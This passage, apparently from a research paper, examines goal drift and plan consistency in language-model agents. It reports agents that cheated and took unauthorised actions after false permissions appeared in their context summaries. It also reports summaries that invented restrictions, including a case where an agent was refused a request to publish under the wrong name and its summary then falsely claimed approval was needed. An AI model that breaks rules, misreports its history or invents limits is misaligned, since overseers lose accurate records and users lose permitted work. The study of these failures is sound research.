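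Goal drift is a departure from a plan with nothing new to justify it, so judged by behaviour, it violates dynamic consistency. But it is poor evidence that an agent's preferences violate independence, because a forgetful expected-utility maximiser would drift too. Drift also doesn't explain every broken rule, since agents that cheated in Salle and colleagues' runs began before the first summary.

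Summaries can add false information as well as lose true information. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries by three small models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. On new tasks, Qwen3-8B invented a restriction in 1.2% of summaries and a permission in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. In one case, the agent asked to publish something under the wrong name and was refused, and its summary then falsely stated that publishing needed approval.

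To test whether such sentences changed the agent's behaviour, Chu restored the environment to the moment of the summary, replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, and ran the agent again. Removing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Removing invented restrictions had no clear effect in the main planned test, where agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the edited one.

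The agents that acted on a false permission may not have been responding to their past for its own sake, because the sentence misled them about what they were allowed to do. But a tester could use Chu's method to test history-independence by keeping the environment and every relevant fact the same and varying only whether the summary mentions a risk the agent has survived.

### What foresight would require

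A sophisticated chooser foresees its own inconsistency. To do the same, a language-model agent would have to predict both how it will choose and what its context will contain when it chooses.

The evidence on self-prediction suggests that many agents would get the first part wrong. If their flattering bias extends to plans, they will expect to keep plans they later drop, which would leave them open to the same money pump as a naive chooser. But Blandfort and Pawar did not ask models whether they would keep to a plan. The later choice in the $3,000 tree may also be easier to predict than the behaviours they studied, since it is a single question that the agent can ask itself in advance.

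An agent with access to its own model could predict a later choice without introspection, by giving the choice to a copy of itself and recording the answer. The forecast would be good only if the copy's context matched the one the agent would have when it made the choice. When Blandfort and Pawar estimated models' behaviour from invented scenarios that resembled the real tests, the correlation with actual behaviour was only 0.14. In a long task, the later context depends on hundreds of future actions and perhaps several summaries that the agent has not written yet.

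An agent that did foresee a switch could prevent it without changing its preferences between lotteries. In the $3,000 tree, it could have its software carry out the gamble automatically, regardless of its later judgement. It could also save its plan and the reason for it in a file, but this works only if it later reads the file and accepts the reason.
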